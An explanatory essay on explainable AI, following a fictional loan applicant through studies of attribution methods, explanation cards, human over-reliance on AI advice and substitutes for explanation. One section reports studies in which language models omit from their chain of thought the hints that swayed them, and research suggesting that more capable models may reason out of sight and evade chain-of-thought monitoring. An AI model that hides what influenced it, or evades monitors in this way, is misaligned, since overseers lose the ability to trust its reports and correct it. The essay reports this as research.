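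These explanations may all be faithful. Suppose Ana's lender had no joint penalty and took off 50 points for a missed payment. Ana would still score 560, but her Shapley values compared with Ben would be −10, −30 and −50, so her missed payment would be the main reason. The different explanation would reflect a real difference between the two rules. Thackshanaramana proves, under some assumptions, that the gap between trees and linear models persists no matter how much data they learn from, provided the outcome depends on interactions, which a linear model cannot represent.

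The type of model is not the only cause of disagreement, however. Neural networks of the same design disagreed in 34.4 per cent of comparisons, probably because training starts from random numbers. The study's most striking contrast is also weaker than it looks, because the two boosted tree models that gave identical rankings were practically copies. They were trained on the same data, and the program's standard settings leave almost nothing to chance.

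Thackshanaramana suggests that a lender train several accurate models and check how well their explanations of a case agree. When the average correlation between four models' rankings was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed 89 per cent of the time. When it was below 0.5, the fifth agreed only 34 per cent of the time. Such a check would show whether a reason holds for many reasonable models or only for the one the lender chose. It wouldn't show whether the explanation is faithful to the lender's model, since the same explanation method could be misleading about all of them.

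### Different questions

Defenders of these methods can reply that the results need not agree, because each method measures something different. SHAP divides the gap between Ana and a reference applicant among the inputs. Resetting one input shows how the output changes when the others stay fixed, and nuSHAP shows which facts were enough to settle the outcome. Létoffé and colleagues themselves note that every way of valuing sets of inputs has its own Shapley values. The zero in their tiny model therefore correctly measures how far input *a* moved the output from the average, but it is misleading if someone takes it to mean that *a* played no part.

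This reply works for most of the disagreements above. But if an explanation is true only as an answer to one question, the provider has to state that question, and few recipients would have asked how to divide 90 points between three inputs. The provider also chooses the question, so a lender could pick the reference applicant that gives the most convenient reason. The reply also doesn't work for a heat map that stays the same when someone scrambles the network, because that map isn't an answer to any question about the network.

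### What an explanation rules out

People usually want to draw a further conclusion from an explanation, such as what will happen if they change something, but even a correct attribution may not support that conclusion. SHAP's comparison of Ana with Ben uses only eight scores, and in all of them the debt ratio is either 45 or 30. A second model could match the lender's rule except that it treats every ratio above 30 as 45. Ana's Shapley values would be the same under both. But if she cut her ratio to 35, the lender's rule would give her 610 points and the second model would still give her 560.

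In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues published a theorem that generalizes this kind of example. It covers every method that meets two conditions. The values it gives the inputs must add up to the gap in the output, and if a model is the sum of two others, each input's value must be the sum of its values for those two. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet these conditions. The researchers proved that if the model could be any of a rich enough range of functions, these methods can be no better than random guessing at telling whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. They add that someone with a specific question can often do better by running the model on changed inputs.

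The theorem concerns the worst case, and a real credit model is unlikely to be so perverse. But the applicant can't tell from the explanation whether it is. Günther and colleagues build on a related result, which they proved in 2025, that attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models. They measure information by what an explanation rules out. Take all the models that would give Ana her score, and then only those that also fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if

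R(models that fit the score and the explanation) < R(models that fit the score)

where R is a measure of flexibility. To calculate it, one draws n applicants at random, labels each of them +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and sees how closely the best model in the group can match the labels. R is the average over many such draws. If the explanation leaves R unchanged, the remaining models can still do almost anything to other applicants, or to Ana once her circumstances change.

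### The guarantee on an explanation card

Günther and colleagues' explanation cards are meant to supply the missing information. To state how far a counterfactual's advice holds, the lender gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every input, with the counterfactual strictly between them, such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

where f is the score and t is the cut-off. The limits form a box around the counterfactual, and the model approves everyone inside it.

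Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a box is informative and that one without it generally is not. The proof assumes only that the score changes continuously with the inputs and lies between 0 and 1. A bare counterfactual gives the model's answer at a single point. The chance that any of the n random applicants falls exactly on that point is zero, so a continuous function can still take any values for them, and R stays the same. A box has some width, so there is a chance that all n applicants land inside it with the label −1. Every model consistent with the box must then give them at least t, whereas without the box some models could give them scores close to 0. The remaining models match those labels less well, so R falls.

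Ana's counterfactual of a 30 per cent debt ratio has no box. It puts her at exactly 620 points, so the lender would refuse her again if her ratio were 31 or her income had fallen to 34. The lender could give her a safer target on a card like this one:

*If you reduce your debt ratio to 25 per cent, we will approve the same application. This remains true as long as your income is at least 33, your debt ratio is at most 28 per cent and you have no more than one missed payment.*

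The lender can check this promise by calculating the score for the worst case in the box. An income of 33, a ratio of 28 and one missed payment give 650 − 14 + 4 − 20 = 620, which is just enough. The lender needs only one calculation because its rule never lowers the score for a higher income or a lower debt ratio. A model with 500 trees might do so somewhere inside the box, so the lender would have to search for exceptions.

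Günther and colleagues' loan card uses a single decision tree, for which the box is easy to find. Everyone who reaches the same end point of the tree gets the same answer, so the questions along the way set the box's limits. The card tells the applicant that his housing doesn't matter but that a change in his job or number of dependants could alter the decision. However, people can already read a small tree. They need the guarantee more for models they can't read, where the box is harder to find. A box can also be too small to be useful, although the card would at least show that. The guarantee ends when the lender changes its model or cut-off, unless the lender agrees to honour it.

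Cards for Shapley values are harder to write. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees on a chart that patients' Shapley values for age rise between ages 43 and 53, and concludes that her 43-year-old patient's predicted risk of heart disease would be higher if he were older. In one of their examples, the prediction falls with age because the values of other inputs change too. Their card therefore adds two dotted lines showing the largest and smallest change in the prediction when the age of similar patients is varied. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not draw that conclusion from the chart. The researchers have not yet tested whether doctors or loan applicants understand the cards.

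### Language models' accounts of themselves

Researchers test whether a language model's stated reasons are truthful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

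Later results show higher rates of faithfulness, but the rates depend on the grader. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic graders to judge the same reasoning from a range of models. One rated 69.7 per cent of it as faithful and the other 82.6 per cent. Their ratings differed most for hints that invite the model to flatter the user. The models also acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

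The same study found that models acknowledged the hint much more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. For a version of DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 98 and 5 per cent. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword search, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. A loan officer who reads only a model's advice and its stated reasons could therefore miss an influence that was acknowledged in the chain of thought.

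*Lie to Me* calls chains of thought "systematically unfaithful". *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the test behind that verdict, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that searching for the hint's words can mislead, since a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. Suppose a manager has written "looks weak to me" on Ana's file, and a language model then advises refusal after reasoning carefully from her debt ratio. Those steps may have produced the advice, even if the remark led the model to look for reasons to refuse. The objection is fair about the word "faithful", but Ana would want to challenge the manager's remark, and the reasoning leaves it out.

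Developers mostly study a related property, monitorability, which is how well someone can detect specific properties of a model's behaviour, such as an intention to cause harm. A model's reasoning can be good enough for this without fully explaining its answer. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. It also noted researchers' concern that monitorability might not last as training methods change or models grow larger.

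Newer evidence supports the worry. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training were better at unwritten reasoning, and some design changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the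 forum LessWrong, collects further evidence that models that predict text better consistently do more unwritten reasoning.

If a model can reach a conclusion without writing anything down, that conclusion may not depend on the reasons it writes. A loan officer can check a stated reason, such as Ana's debt ratio, by changing the ratio and asking the model again. But to discover that the manager's remark influenced the advice, the officer would first have to suspect that it did, then delete the remark and see whether the advice changed.

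## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Suppose a loan officer reviews Ana's refusal while her file still contains the clerk's typing error. The computer's explanation is that her debt ratio of 45 per cent counted most against her. This accurately describes what the model did, but it makes a wrong refusal look reasonable. An explanation helps a decision-maker if it leads her to follow good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers call following bad advice over-reliance and ignoring good advice under-reliance.

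An experiment can detect over-reliance only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who accepted all of it would have made no mistakes.

### Agreeing with right and wrong answers

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults hard questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw a language model's answer, which was wrong half the time, and then gave their own. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The explanations were paragraphs of supporting facts, as language models usually give, rather than accounts of how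 the model produced its answer.

| What came with the answer | Participants who agreed when it was right | Participants who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, participants agreed more often with wrong ones than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. It also reduced the share of participants who said they would probably ask a follow-up question, from 71 per cent to 28 per cent for right answers and by a similar amount for wrong ones.

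Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as one would want an explanation to do. This is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Those who did were correct more often when the model was wrong than those who did not (37 per cent against 24), but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with these explanations 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for consistent wrong ones, so most still accepted an answer that the text below it contradicted.

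Earlier systems had a similar effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 1,626 people, who judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence level were right 89 per cent of the time. When the words that most influenced the AI were also highlighted, accuracy was 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

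On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer helped when the answer was right and did harm when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves. Explanations written by human experts didn't improve overall accuracy either, though people liked them. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent rated the AI's help as useful when an expert had written the explanations, against 57 per cent when they saw only the AI's confidence.

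Bansal and colleagues also explained why so many previous studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. In those studies, the AI was much more accurate than the participants. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent of the time with an AI that gave explanations, while the AI alone spotted them 87 per cent of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will make them more accurate, even an explanation that doesn't help them judge when to disagree.

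### Readable models and a flat with three bathrooms

Poor explanations of opaque models might account for these results, and a readable model might do better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants could see its formula, and others saw only its predictions. All versions predicted the same price for each ordinary flat, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

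People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they were no more inclined to follow its predictions than people who saw the opaque eight-fact version. They would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely, because its estimates were better than theirs.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula could have noticed the mistake from that figure, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them from the flat itself. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added a note for some participants saying that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula practically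 disappeared.

The third experiment asked people for their own estimate before they saw the model. It measured how far they then moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who first guesses $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave about the same weight to the clear two-fact model as to the opaque eight-fact model. But people who saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than such people had been in the earlier experiments, possibly because they had already looked closely at each flat. This comparison is only suggestive, because the third experiment also had a shorter training phase and showed the flats in a different order.

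These results are compatible with the story of the pneumonia model, in which doctors found a dangerous rule about asthma. Those experts read the model before anyone used it and had time to ask whether each rule made sense. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested laypeople who had to judge one output after another. A readable model may therefore be more useful to someone inspecting it than to someone who works with it every day.

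### Clinicians with a biased adviser

Participants recruited online have little at stake and usually no expertise, so experiments with professionals are more relevant to serious decisions. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them received an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 received the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays.

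Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate. A normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With heat maps the loss was 9.1 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heat maps that revealed the AI's bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the map should have ignored the AI's advice. Heat maps may be a bad way to convey such a fault. A sentence such as "this model treats old age as evidence of pneumonia" might have worked better, but the study did not test one.

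Explanations also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and 88.5 per cent with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (16 per cent) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence on clinicians is weaker than the number of papers suggests.

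### A hundred experiments together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / (typical spread of scores)

Compared with people alone, people with AI did much better (g = 0.64). Compared with whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI, the combination did slightly worse (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which of the two was better to begin with:

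| | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

In one study, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

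Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide the work between people and AI. That may go too far, because the experiments varied enormously and an average across them could hide a kind of explanation that works well. The experiments also all predate the language models that people now use. But AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, and in the older experiments, adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better than people at the task. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right about the cause, decision-makers will find it harder to spot an AI's mistakes as it improves, and explanations alone will not give them enough help.

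### Why people over-rely and what reduces it

People can accept an explanation without the effort of checking it, and they may treat its mere existence as a sign that the system is competent. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' study wrote that a one-sentence answer felt incomplete or was too hard to trust. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) cite evidence in *Sensible AI* that access to explanation tools often leads machine learning practitioners, as well as ordinary users, to trust models too much.

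If effort is the problem, an explanation should help when it makes checking the answer easier than doing the task oneself. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023, in five studies where 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. The AI suggested an exit, and its explanation could show the path. Whether people over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how easy the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn by being right. Anyone can check a drawn path by following it, but most explanations of loan decisions or diagnoses can't be used to check the answer this way. A loan officer who knows that the debt ratio mattered most still doesn't know whether the applicant will repay.

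Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice, some had to wait for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and the designs worked better for people who enjoy hard thinking. *Is That Clear?* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that the designs users like can differ from those that make them rely on AI appropriately. A company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction could therefore choose the wrong one.

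The same review mentions two methods that suit language models. A model can express doubt in the first person, which can make people rely on its answers less, or ask questions that prompt users to reason about its claims, which can help them recognise flawed ones. However, relying less on a model does not necessarily make people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues tested an explanation that adapted to the AI's confidence. It argued only for the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and also for the runner-up when it was not. People agreed with the AI less in the uncertain cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Rejecting bad advice helped only if they then found the right answer themselves.

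People are better placed to do that if they know things the model doesn't. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, describes how US child welfare staff decide which reports of abuse to investigate, in some counties with the help of a computer's risk score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses such a score, a technical fault gave some families the wrong one. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had no explanation that revealed the fault, but they had other information about the family. This evidence comes from real decisions, unlike the evidence from most of the experiments, and it suggests that Ana's loan officer would gain more from seeing Ana's bank statements than from a better explanation of her score.

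### What decision subjects understand

An explanation can have different effects on whether the person subject to a decision understands how the system works, considers it fair, and goes along with the decision.

In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people, explaining an Austrian algorithm to them and studying how they understood it. The algorithm was meant to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work, but the employment agency halted the project after legal objections. Everyone saw a flow chart in which the algorithm places a fictional job-seeker in the middle group and an employee confirms the result. Some read comments on the chart, some explored an interactive version, and some had it explained in conversation. The researchers looked for six signs of understanding from educational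 research, including whether people could explain the algorithm in their own words, apply it to a new case and see it from someone else's position.

The algorithm makes a good test because judging its fairness takes some thought. Being a woman lowered a person's predicted chances, and care duties counted only for women. A lower prediction could bring more support, but for people in the lowest group it meant referral to a different facility. After the explanation, participants could discuss whether this was fair, and those who had understood it better did so in more detail. The conversations engaged participants and exposed gaps in their understanding as they arose. The study had 30 participants and no group that went without an explanation, so it can show how people come to understand an algorithm but not how much an explanation adds.

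*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a much larger trial that tested whether people could use what they had understood. It asked 8,860 adults to imagine being five different credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision about each. Three of the decisions were wrong. In one, the algorithm had used a record of a debt collection that had never happened. In another, it had refused someone who earned £180,000 solely because of past debt collections. In the third, it had ignored an income of £280,000.

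Each participant received one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where the data came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second gave the factors the algorithm had used and their importance. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule.

| | Data | Factors | Data and factors | Data, factors and rule |
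|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the decision based on incorrect data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged the decision based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the decision that ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Knew which factor mattered most | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

The fuller explanations taught people which factor mattered most, but also made them more confident and worse at recognising a flawed rule. In each of the four groups, about 94 per cent accepted the correct refusal, so people with less information were not better at recognising the flawed rule simply because they challenged everything.

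Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. More text may make an error harder to find, and a stated rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed the rule instead of whether the rule makes sense. Another possibility is that listing the factors an algorithm used draws attention away from those it ignored, such as a very high income. The applicant's profile still showed the income, but the explanation didn't prompt people to think about it.

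The trial has several limits as evidence about real lending. Everyone received an explanation with the decision, so the trial can't show whether explanations are better than none. The researchers judged the decisions by their own predictions of who would miss a payment, and a cautious lender might defend refusing someone with a record of debt collection. Participants judged imaginary applications, although they earned money for correct answers. The most reassuring result for Ana is that over 90 per cent of people found incorrect data whichever explanation they received, including the one that left out how the algorithm weighed the data.

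### Trust, fairness and the wish to appeal

Explanations have a stronger effect on how people feel about a decision. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* publicised a study in which researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked in general, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants gave all ratings on a seven-point scale.

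Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.33 among people who had read how the AI reached its recommendation, and to 4.46 among those who had read only how the system worked in general. A general description doesn't show whether a particular ruling was right, yet it discouraged appeals almost as much as reasons specific to the case. According to the researchers, explanations worked mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the effect on trust.

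A court that explains its decision shows a kind of respect, and feeling respected matters, but that feeling is a poor guide to whether someone should appeal. Belton and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and others in which the scenario affected people's sense of justice more than the way the researchers explained the decision did.

Even an explanation with no content can increase compliance. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people queuing for a photocopier to let someone go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if they were given no reason, 94 per cent if the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93 per cent if it was the empty "because I have to make copies". In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea with an app that recommended meals to 30 people, and found that empty explanations produced about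 as much trust as real ones.

The photocopier study also had a more hopeful result, which accounts of it often leave out. When the person asking had 20 pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than giving none (24 per cent agreed in both cases), while the real reason persuaded 42 per cent. People seem to examine reasons more carefully when they have more to lose. A refused loan matters more than a wait at a photocopier, so applicants may be harder to placate than users of a meal app. But the intention to appeal fell in the Dublin study, which shows that general reassurance can still sway people when the stakes are serious, at least when those stakes are imagined.

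Fewer complaints can be a bad sign. In a hypothetical example, a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them by mistake, and corrects every mistake that someone contests. It tests two letters.

| | No explanation | Reassuring letter | Informative letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly refused people who contest | 380 of 950 | 190 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Wrongly refused people who contest | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
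| Total complaints | 400 | 200 | 230 |
| Mistakes that remain | 30 | 40 | 10 |

The reassuring letter halves the complaints but leaves ten more people wrongly refused. The informative letter produces slightly more complaints than the reassuring one but leads to the correction of four times as many mistakes. A lender that measured only acceptance would choose the reassuring letter. To find out whether an explanation gives people good reason to accept a decision, researchers need to know which decisions are wrong and count responses to those separately, as Belton and colleagues did.

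Hardly any researchers have tested whether explanations help people who receive real decisions. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases went through them. Evaluators had mostly asked the staff who operate the tools whether they were satisfied and had saved time.

### What the public wants when accuracy is at stake

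People generally want AI to be explainable, but they often want accuracy more. In 2022 Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues published seven studies with 2,475 participants, who valued being able to understand AI across a wide range of uses. They considered it more important when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce. But when they had to choose between explainability and accuracy, high stakes and scarcity also led them to put accuracy first.

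Surveys record quick reactions, and people might think differently after hearing the arguments. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 on two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 members of the public, that spent five days in 2019 weighing accuracy against explanation. For each of four uses, jurors chose between three AI systems, ranging from the least accurate with a full explanation to the most accurate with none. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. For shortlisting job applicants and deciding whether to send offenders to a rehabilitation programme, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy.

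The jurors' reasons reflect differences between these uses. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly and can do little with the reasons for a diagnosis. A rejected job applicant could use an explanation to improve the next application, and jurors also thought explanations would help people find and correct bias. Correct answers are also relatively clear in medicine, whereas people disagree about who deserves a job or a second chance, so "95 per cent accurate" means less in those decisions.

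Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country, and both projects asked people to choose between accuracy and explanation, when a lender with ordinary financial data may be able to have nearly all of both. Even so, their answers count against making explainability a strict condition everywhere, particularly in medicine. In hiring and justice, the jurors preferred explanations partly because they expected them to expose unfair rules. The credit trial gives reason to doubt that applicants will spot the unfairness, since each sees one decision and a persuasive account of it. An auditor who can compare thousands of decisions is more likely to find it.

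## What could make an unexplained decision acceptable?

The citizens' jurors who prioritized accuracy in diagnosing strokes were willing to accept a diagnosis without reasons if it was more likely to be right. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed reliability, among other things, as a substitute for explaining how a model reached its output. Each proposal still requires someone to receive information, though not always the person the decision is about.

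| Proposed substitute | Who still has to receive what |
|---|---|
| Tested reliability | Regulators and other experts need the test results, including those for different groups and from actual use. The decision subject needs an assurance that the experts have checked. |
| The standard that applies to human decision-makers | The decision subject needs the few factors that mattered most. |
| Evidence for contesting the decision | The decision subject needs her data, a way to test changes to it, and the extent to which equally good models disagree about her. The decision-maker needs any relevant facts the model left out. |
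| A justification | The decision subject and a reviewer need the facts, the rules and the argument that support the decision. |

### Tested reliability

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) uses these drugs to argue that medicine has never required doctors to understand how a treatment works before using it. To explain a recommendation fully, an expert needs a causal model of the field and principles for acting on it. Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or mistaken, so London thinks that carefully testing whether a recommendation works can be more valuable than explaining it.

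Doctors can have an easily understood reason for a treatment and still be wrong. In the 1980s they gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. But in a trial published in 1989, 56 of the 730 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 22 of the 725 who took a placebo.

In 2021 the philosophers Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that a doctor is justified in believing an opaque medical model's output if the process behind it gives correct results most of the time. The doctor can judge this from how the developers validated the model, whether it still works when conditions vary, its record in earlier use, and what experts think of it. Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency would add much, because someone who uses a readable model to explain an opaque one then has to show that the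 readable one deserves trust. But they also hold that a justified belief about a patient's illness does not settle what the doctor should do about it.

One objection is that a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate it is for any particular person. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare blood disorder, and a model is right about 950 of the 1,000. It could be right about 931 of the 950 patients without the disorder (98 per cent) but only 19 of the 50 with it (38 per cent). The overall accuracy would be 95 per cent, which would mislead anyone with the disorder.

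Huang and Grote imagine such a patient, a vegan named Yaojun. A hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, and people with that condition tend to have too much iron. Yaojun accepts that the model is 95 per cent accurate, so he has to show that he is probably among the 5 per cent it gets wrong. To do that, he has to learn that the prediction depended on his diet and know enough medicine to see why the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. Testing the model on separate groups would help only if the testers had thought of his group and had enough patients from it.

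Drug trials report averages too, but a doctor can often see whether a drug is helping a patient and stop it if it isn't. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so a model could turn away reliable borrowers for years without its measured accuracy falling. The lender could check for this by approving a random sample of applicants below the cut-off, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

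Borrowers and the economy also change, while a molecule of aspirin does not. Huang and Grote point out that a test predicts later performance only if it is large enough and the new cases resemble the old ones. Records held back for testing can also share a fault with the training records, as those of the pneumonia patients with asthma did. The comparison with drugs therefore sets a high standard. Before approving a drug, regulators usually want a trial in which some patients receive it and others do not. An equivalent trial for a diagnostic model would compare patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors did not. It would also show whether doctors ignore the model or follow it blindly.

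Even a model that passed such a trial would give Ana no reasons. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo at which 1,000 people are in the seats but only 499 have paid. If the organiser sues one of them at random, that person probably didn't pay, yet it would seem unfair for him to lose on that evidence alone. Ana is in a similar position if the lender's only defence is that its model is usually right. A stroke patient has less to complain about, because she and her doctor both want the treatment most likely to work, and they may soon find out whether it has. Reliability comes closest to replacing explanation when the two sides share an aim and mistakes are discovered, so it is a better substitute in medicine than in lending or parole.

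Most of the evidence of reliability has to go to people who can assess it. Huang and Grote suggest giving the public a model card, a short document stating how well a model performs and which value judgements went into its design. The card would be more useful to Yaojun if it also listed the conditions for which nobody had tested the model.

### Are human decisions any clearer?

Experiments have found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think this double standard comes from overrating human explanations. They quote a researcher who says human credit checkers are more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young applicant than for an unshaven one. They also cite a review which found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors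 in similar ways, even though nearly all of them try to be impartial. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. People can therefore give a reason for a decision without knowing that it differs from the real one.

In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee said that AI with a substantial impact on someone's life was unacceptable without a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that human decision-makers could not meet this standard if it requires an account of their internal processes, and worry that the standard would keep better tools out of medicine, law and finance, the fields with the most to gain from them.

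One proposal is a lower standard, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. Behaviour can be explained by the laws of physics (the physical stance), by how a thing's parts work together (the design stance), or by treating the thing as an agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). An intentional explanation might be that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she had overspent the week before and was saving for a house. This is a good explanation even though it leaves out her neurons. The equivalent for an algorithm would be a list of the factors that counted most, or a change that would have altered the result. For instance, a driver might learn that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night.

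This argument doesn't excuse Ana's lender from explaining its refusal. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and dispute only its form. They say the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides, so parole decisions need regular checks of their results, while a web page ranking may need only a certificate. Comparing machines with people can also lead to stricter rules for people. If loan officers cannot say why they refuse applicants, perhaps the law should demand more from them, as US credit law already does.

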